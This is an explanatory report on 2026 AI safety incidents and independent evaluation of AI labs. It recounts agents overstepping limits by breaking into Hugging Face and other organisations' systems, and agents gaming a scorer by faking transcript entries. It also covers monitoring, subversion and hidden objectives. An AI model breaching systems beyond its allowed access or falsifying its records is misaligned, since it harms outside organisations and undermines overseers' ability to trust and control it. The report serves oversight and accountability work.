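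Outside researchers carried out the third investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting.

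| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Its server logs and some of the agents' logs | Monitoring alerts, server records, transcripts | Message board and about 1,300 transcripts |
| Scale of the attack | About 17,600 actions | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers | About 700 agents |
| Likely motive | Stealing the test's solutions | Solving the test's tasks | Learning how the test was scored |

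### How many agents took part, and why

The agents worked through a shared base, so Hugging Face's logs did not reliably show how many there were. The timeline mostly refers to a single "agent". Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined.

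The messages also showed how the agents organised themselves. While one agent was active, it handed out about 10 percent of all assignments on the board, and other agents passed on parts of those assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. With so small a sample, the true share of agents could be anywhere from 17 to 48 percent.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to ExploitGym. This was a reasonable inference from what they took, and the company presented it as an inference. But Wijk and colleagues think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks had already worked out the string they were supposed to capture, but didn't submit it because they wrongly believed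 that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues' account is better supported because they could read what the agents wrote before and during the attack. An investigator with only the victim's logs would have had trouble telling the two motives apart, since either could lead an agent to the same datasets.

### Whether the transcripts were complete and genuine

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how an attack worked, but not how many agents stayed out of it, because the search leaves out most of the agents that did not take part. After the investigators reported that their data was incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used the message board and found 1,196 transcripts.

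To check for gaps, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimate that the agents in their data produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. The method is good because it checks one record against another, but a sample of 100 messages is too small to give much precision. If they had traced 98 of them, for example, the 95 percent Wilson interval would run from 93 to 99 percent.

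At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, also contained entries that agents had faked, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. All the fakes that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. More skilful fakes would be harder to spot. The message board was also vulnerable to tampering, because agents had administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied its contents. Investigators therefore need at least one log that the agents can't reach, such as a record of network traffic on a separate system.

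### What went wrong when AI read the transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only spot-check. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. An AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second one suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the code.

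GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, which made it an awkward choice of analyst. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. A second reading by an uninvolved model would have helped, and the investigators could have concentrated on the passages where the two models disagreed. GLM-5.2 can run on anyone's servers, so OpenAI could have used it without sending its transcripts elsewhere.

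### Who paid and who set the terms

Hugging Face and OpenAI presumably paid for their own investigations. Outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI had retained them to assist its lawyers. METR took no payment, although its team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's control over the scope and the text probably mattered more than the free access. The seven questions the two sides agreed on didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report points out. They also admit that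 worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

The investigators also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented them from testing whether the model would do the same again, or worse. METR wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

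### Searching old test runs for other break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day the company had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

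Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless runs, it would raise about 141 false alarms, which a small team could check. Missed cases are harder to check for, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how many there are. Rereading a random thousand of the runs the search cleared would probably turn up nothing, even if it had missed half the incidents. A better check would be to plant transcripts of known break-ins among the others and count how many the search finds.

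Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left a connection open. This explains how the break-ins started but doesn't fully excuse Claude Opus 4.7, which eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, though that never led it to stop. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder interpretation. It said it was discussing an independent review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

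The UK's AISI noticed its own incident while it was still happening. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the institute detected "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems on 28 July. It began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, says the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm. AISI had given the agents internet access but hadn't explicitly told them what they weren't allowed to do with it, according to Pinsent Masons.

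AISI's rate of one run in 12 is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the two figures measure different things. AISI counted failed attempts in tests where it had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a much larger and more varied set of runs. Comparing incident rates between organisations requires knowing what each one counted and which runs it searched.

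### How long the public waited

| Incident | Start | Public disclosure | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days |
| Claude's break-ins at three organisations | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | 25 July | 4 August | 10 days |
| OpenAI models' alleged access to Australian government data | June | 16 November at the latest | Up to 5½ months |

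The last row comes from a lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites.

The public found out within days when somebody noticed the activity quickly. However, a victim may know it was attacked without knowing who did it. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement before anyone had identified the attacker, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint after OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

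### What developers have to report

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. They have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, which nobody has alleged in the Hugging Face case. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The faked transcripts might qualify, although the agents were trying to fool a scorer in a hacking test. Either way, a report wouldn't tell the public much, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests and provides only for anonymised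 annual summaries, starting in 2027.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice gives them five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. As cep argued, the Hugging Face breach may fall outside the reporting duty because it happened during a test.

Both deadlines depend on when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic discovered its April incident in July, so a 15-day limit would have started about three months late. A developer that never searches its transcripts would have nothing to report. Lawmakers could require developers to review their test logs at regular intervals. They could also require reports of near misses, such as the agents' takeover of OpenAI's software store in late June, which the company discovered on 5 July, days before the attack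 on Hugging Face.

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database mostly record incidents that someone has already disclosed. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a typical entry, with a short AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident.

Second-hand accounts also introduce errors. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a joint demand by 15 states, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model that drove the attack was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. Whether the model was released could be decisive under the AI Act.

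### What the logging rules leave out

The AI Act also has rules on logs, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that assesses claims for welfare benefits. These systems must record events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. The rules haven't taken effect yet, and they won't cover a general-purpose model that a developer is testing in its own laboratory. The Act lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification.

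The July investigations suggest that such a list should include a time for every action, a separate identity for every agent, a copy of the log that agents can't alter, and a minimum period for keeping test logs. The transcripts that METR's team received had no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and check their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. Many of OpenAI's test runs also shared one set of credentials for the software store, which makes it harder to tell from the store's records which agent did what. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after two months, it couldn't have found the April incident in July.

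Software such as Inspect already saves full transcripts of tests, so developers wouldn't have to start from nothing. But a transcript records only what passes through the testing software. In July, the investigators also needed the message board, the outside computer and Hugging Face's server logs, and no single organisation held all of these.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

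The complaint also says that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Bonta as referring to "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and the number can't be compared with other developers' records unless those developers count the same things.

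California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant, so the court order and the profits are probably worth more to the state.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published. The report by Wijk and colleagues supports his point about openness, since OpenAI gave them a lot of data. It can't show that the safeguards were adequate,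 because that was outside its scope. To argue that the attack was foreseeable, the state could cite OpenAI's own account of the alerts on 27 June and 5 July. If the case goes ahead, California's lawyers could also ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over records that METR's team never saw, including those on how the company trained the research model.

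## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach was over, METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders, whom they call embedded evaluators, work inside their companies for weeks or months while staff are still training and testing new models.

Anthropic pledged in September to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the accord's signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That description doesn't specify how much access evaluators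 get, so a company could honor the accord and still fall well short of the September pledge.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, external evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint (the last copy saved during training), shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests miss important risks. A model can do harm while the company is using it internally, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every place where the model runs. And a model may behave better because it recognises the test.

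Apollo says tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident. This is clearly right about the research model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, but that doesn't weaken its argument.

Reading a company's documents only partly closes the gap in what outsiders know. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that, when reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This was much more than the public got, but a reviewer in this position still has to know what to ask and rely on answers the company writes.

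### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What she takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline |
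| AAL-2 | More confidential information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | Nothing that could hide a serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If a developer says its software monitors every copy of a new model, an auditor at the lowest level might test the monitoring on one system and accept the company's list of the others. At AAL-2, she might also interview engineers and review records of where the model ran. At AAL-4, she would have to be sure that no unmonitored copy was running on undisclosed computers.

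Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet. The technical difficulty is clearest at AAL-4, where an auditor has to show that nothing is missing. The auditor would probably need a full account of the company's computing power, which is hard to produce, and logs that neither staff nor AI agents could have altered. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had faked some entries in their own transcripts. The organisational difficulty presumably includes finding enough experts and getting a company to open almost everything to them. Brundage and colleagues ask governments, charities and developers to fund research on the higher levels, and the leading companies to try them early.

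Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the paper, so it partly reflects what evaluators hoped to get. Companies change their systems constantly, so an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The paper proposes that conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This proposal suits embedded work especially well, because an evaluator who is still working inside the company is much more likely to notice when that happens.

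### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to its internal tools. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

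The restriction on architecture matters most for the audit, because how a model is built can affect how well outsiders can monitor it. Anthropic is concerned about sharing these details because METR also works with its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The embedded team also works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

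The fear of leaks has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This should discourage Anthropic from redacting information merely because it is embarrassing.

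The terms followed difficult negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later Reuters story carried by NDTV, says that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR's own proposal, published the day before the announcement, asked developers to let reviewers interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

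Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly dispute redactions | None named |
| 3 | Like an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

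SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable review from the lowest tier would be fairly weak evidence, because a reader couldn't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after this review.

### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI tried a similar arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and kept their work devices on the premises, according to CNA. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report,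 while the public received a summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators weren't free to disclose what it had redacted.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo published the most detailed terms. A team of six will spend four months looking for "subversion", which means a model covertly undermining its developer's attempts to align or control it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the four areas that the team will examine, which OpenAI phrases as claims:

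1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo can see relevant code, datasets and training results, and can query intermediate checkpoints. Its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not because the information would make OpenAI look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

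| | Summer pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two | Six | Six |
| Duration | Three weeks | Under way since October 2026 | Four months |
| Access | Code and documentation | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | What OpenAI shares for four agreed claims |
| Talking to staff | Some technical staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Only people OpenAI selects |
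| Publication | A broad summary | METR's own assessments, with no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact, and evaluators couldn't disclose it | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect |

According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

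Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the claim or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds a log that confirms it. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps unfounded rumours out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether undocumented facts are published. An employee with a serious complaint may also not be on the list of people Apollo can meet.

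The other three arrangements differ a good deal:

- METR intends to carry out two assessments. One looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities within it. The other would test OpenAI's monitoring again, and the two sides had agreed on it only provisionally.
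- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

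Goodfire's work therefore looks more like consulting than auditing, as Mowshowitz observes. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

OpenAI says the assessors have access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. This is less access than an employee has, and Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's pledge, though he welcomes the evaluations. He says former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI dictated different terms to each assessor, and quotes a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms confirm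 these points.

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at a group called Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. This is a single report from a minor outlet, so it needs confirmation. If Apollo's final reports list important questions it couldn't assess, that will be better evidence that the limits affected the evaluation.

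METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues, because the team can look across the company and doesn't have to wait for Anthropic to answer its questions. Apollo gets unusually deep access at OpenAI, but to a smaller part of the company, and it has to trust OpenAI's choice of staff and documents. Neither evaluator could rule out deliberate deception.

### What behavioural tests can't verify

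*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that laws increasingly rely on claims that nobody can check by watching a model's outputs. Its main examples are claims that something is absent, such as hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during a test produces the same record as a model that never had one.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean test should reassure an overseer. If H means that the model has a hidden objective, then

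P(H | clean) = P(H) × P(clean | H) / [P(H) × P(clean | H) + P(no H) × P(clean | no H)]

Suppose she starts with a 10 percent suspicion, and a harmless model always passes. If a model with a hidden objective would also always pass, because it recognises the test, the result is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90), which is still 10 percent. She has learned nothing, and repeating the test 1,000 times wouldn't help. Now suppose she has a method that catches 95 percent of models with hidden objectives and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. After a clean result, her suspicion should fall to about 0.6 percent:

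0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.006

No such method exists yet for hidden objectives. The closest evidence Seth and Sankarapu cite comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. In one experiment, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. But the experiment measured single answers in scenarios designed to involve concealment, and a model with a hidden objective might answer honestly nearly all the time. Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods for reading a model's internals aren't mature enough to close the gap on their own. They also accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias.

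For each of 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, the paper compares the access that the accepted evidence would require with the access that independent evaluators have. It ranks access in five steps, from lowest to highest: observing behaviour, documents, grey-box access, white-box access and "state-embedded" access. If the required step is higher than the available one, the paper calls the difference an "audit gap". A framework is rated green if evaluators can already check its claims, amber if a secure access arrangement could close the gap, and red if evaluators would need access that they don't have at any scale. Singapore's AI Verify is partly green, the EU's duties for models with systemic risk are amber, and California's SB 53 is red.

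### What the new access changes

Seth and Sankarapu based these ratings on the access evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, and excluded one-off arrangements. By that rule, the new agreements barely change the comparison, because they cover two companies and are mostly pilots. But the ratings no longer describe the best access an outside evaluator can get. METR can now study how Anthropic trained a model and how its safeguards work, which a developer would previously have described in a document.

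Access to checkpoints also allows new tests. If Apollo finds that a model began to hide mistakes halfway through training, it can compare copies from before and after the change and look at which answers the training rewarded in between. Seth and Sankarapu want to add comparisons before and after training, among other evidence, to voluntary agreements.

Records of internal use help with the problem of models that recognise tests. A model writing ordinary code for an OpenAI engineer has less reason to think it is being evaluated, so good behaviour there is more informative than in a test. These records are still behavioural evidence, though, and the strength of Apollo's third claim depends on its fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, a search that found no attempts would be much weaker evidence that there were none.

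The evidence from model internals that the paper describes as most important is still the hardest for the public to get. Goodfire will study it, but mainly for OpenAI's benefit. At Anthropic, a team that can't see the architecture may struggle to check whether a probe works as the company says, unless Anthropic shares the details.

### Who pays the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and developers to accept standard terms that prevent them from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

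METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on donors, foundations and public bodies, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR announced in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. Free use of the companies' models is a benefit, but an evaluator with that much other funding can do without it.

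Anthropic does pay its other large partner, the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a harsh report on a leading model could hurt its main business. The present arrangement is not independent. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

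An unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to come back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's State Assembly, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators feel they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. METR's team admitted to a similar worry after the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports helps with publication, but the company can still decide whom to invite next year.

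More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September proposing a partial remedy. They want developers to give several outside groups the same access as their own safety staff and to leave those groups full editorial control. If one group softened its findings, another might expose it. The EU's plan to score evaluators' independence would help readers judge each group, but companies would still choose their evaluators.

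### The comparison with rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade bundles of loans. If one agency refused to give the top grade, a bank could take its business to another. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects AI auditors to behave the same way. He points out that government certification of the rating agencies didn't prevent the failure. The penalties came years later and were too small to threaten the agencies' survival, while refusing to give top grades would have cost them customers immediately.

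He criticises a proposal by the non-profit Fathom for "independent verification organisations". The government would set safety standards and license private bodies to certify developers against them. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. The analogy is strong for this scheme, because a developer would be buying a certificate with financial value and would prefer the quickest and cheapest supplier.

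The comparison with rating agencies fits METR's work at Anthropic less well. METR doesn't earn a fee, and it publishes findings with reasons, whereas rating agencies issued grades. Anthropic also can't get a legal benefit from a favourable report, at least for now. However, OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of four evaluators, and a developer that can do this could give the best access to the evaluator that asks the fewest difficult questions.

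Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition meant to make auditors innovate. But he also thinks this competition would mostly reward speed and low prices, so losing it may be acceptable.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, says six people can't audit a company like Anthropic (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic compares its scheme to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of experience to draw on. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

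Apollo's six people are still a big improvement. The three researchers who had six days at OpenAI had at most 18 working days on site between them. Apollo's six will have about 500 working days if they work full time for four months.

Whether that is enough depends on what they are looking for. If an evaluator reads 300 randomly chosen records and finds no problem, she can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the records contain one. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records read.) That sample is large enough to find common problems. But Anthropic's search for past break-ins found about one per 23,500 test runs, and she would have to read about 70,000 records to have a 95 percent chance of finding one at that rate. Software can read the records, but someone has to check its results.

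A small team also needs the company to act on its warnings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI mainly cover what evaluators can see and say. Unlike the European Commission, an embedded non-profit can't order a company to stop a training run.

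### California's verification laws

California has begun to regulate the evaluators themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in 2026. SB 813 sets standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. The laws partly revive an idea from SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required outside judgments on the safety of advanced models. Seth and Sankarapu note that its successor, SB 53, dropped that requirement.

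A hospital or a city council could use a registry to find organisations that audit AI, and standards for those organisations could exclude any with obvious conflicts of interest. Neither would specify what an auditor has to examine. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on that and on whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators. The group was due to report in November 2026.

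Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements would prevent companies from staging tests just to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that an organisation that commissions an assessment only because the law demands it tends to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both effects are plausible, and New York's hiring law has shown how little a company may do when the required audit is narrow. A law that required access to training records and staff, and protected the right to publish, would leave less room for a token audit than one that required only a certificate.

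The registry could also help reduce lenient auditing. If California required audits, it could assign each developer an evaluator from the registry and pay for the work from a fund that all developers contribute to. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, favours this kind of pooled funding.

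## Proofs that check a model without revealing it

METR can look inside Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it. A bank that scores borrowers with its own model is unlikely to give an outside auditor that much access, since the model is valuable and the bank trained it on people's financial records. But the auditor shouldn't have to take the bank's word that the scores come from the model it declared. Three methods can give her evidence while the model stays secret:

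- In a zero-knowledge proof, the company proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular result.
- In an attested audit, the model and the test run inside a protected area of a chip, and the chip signs a statement of what it ran.
- In remote analysis, the auditor's code goes to the company's data, and only approved results come out.

### How a bank can prove where a credit score came from

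Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, work through the bank's case:

1. The bank converts its model into a long list of additions and multiplications.
2. It publishes a commitment, which is a hash of this list, the model's weights and any tables the calculation needs. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the weights or find a second model with the same hash.
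3. It gives the auditor a key for checking proofs.
4. It runs the model on a case from a set that the regulator has approved, and produces a proof that the committed model gave this score.
5. The auditor checks the proof with the key. The check fails if the bank used a different model or a case from outside the set.

In symbols, the bank proves that it knows secret numbers w for which

C(x, w) = y

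C is the list of calculations, x is the information the auditor can see, w stands for the weights and y is the score. A tiny model might multiply income by one weight and debt by another, then add the results. If the bank's weights are 3 and −1, an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 110. Many other pairs of weights would give the same score, so the auditor can't tell which pair the bank uses. If she also saw a second applicant's figures and score, she could solve for both weights. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing beyond what the visible inputs and outputs already reveal, so a bank with a simple model still has to limit how many scores it discloses.

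The auditor doesn't have to repeat the calculation. The bank encodes every intermediate result in polynomials, which are formulas such as 2x³ + 5x + 1, and commits to them. If every step was correct, certain polynomials are identical, and if any step was wrong, they differ. Two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x) can have the same value at no more than d points. The auditor can therefore compare them at one random point out of p possible ones:

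P(a false proof passes) ≤ d / p

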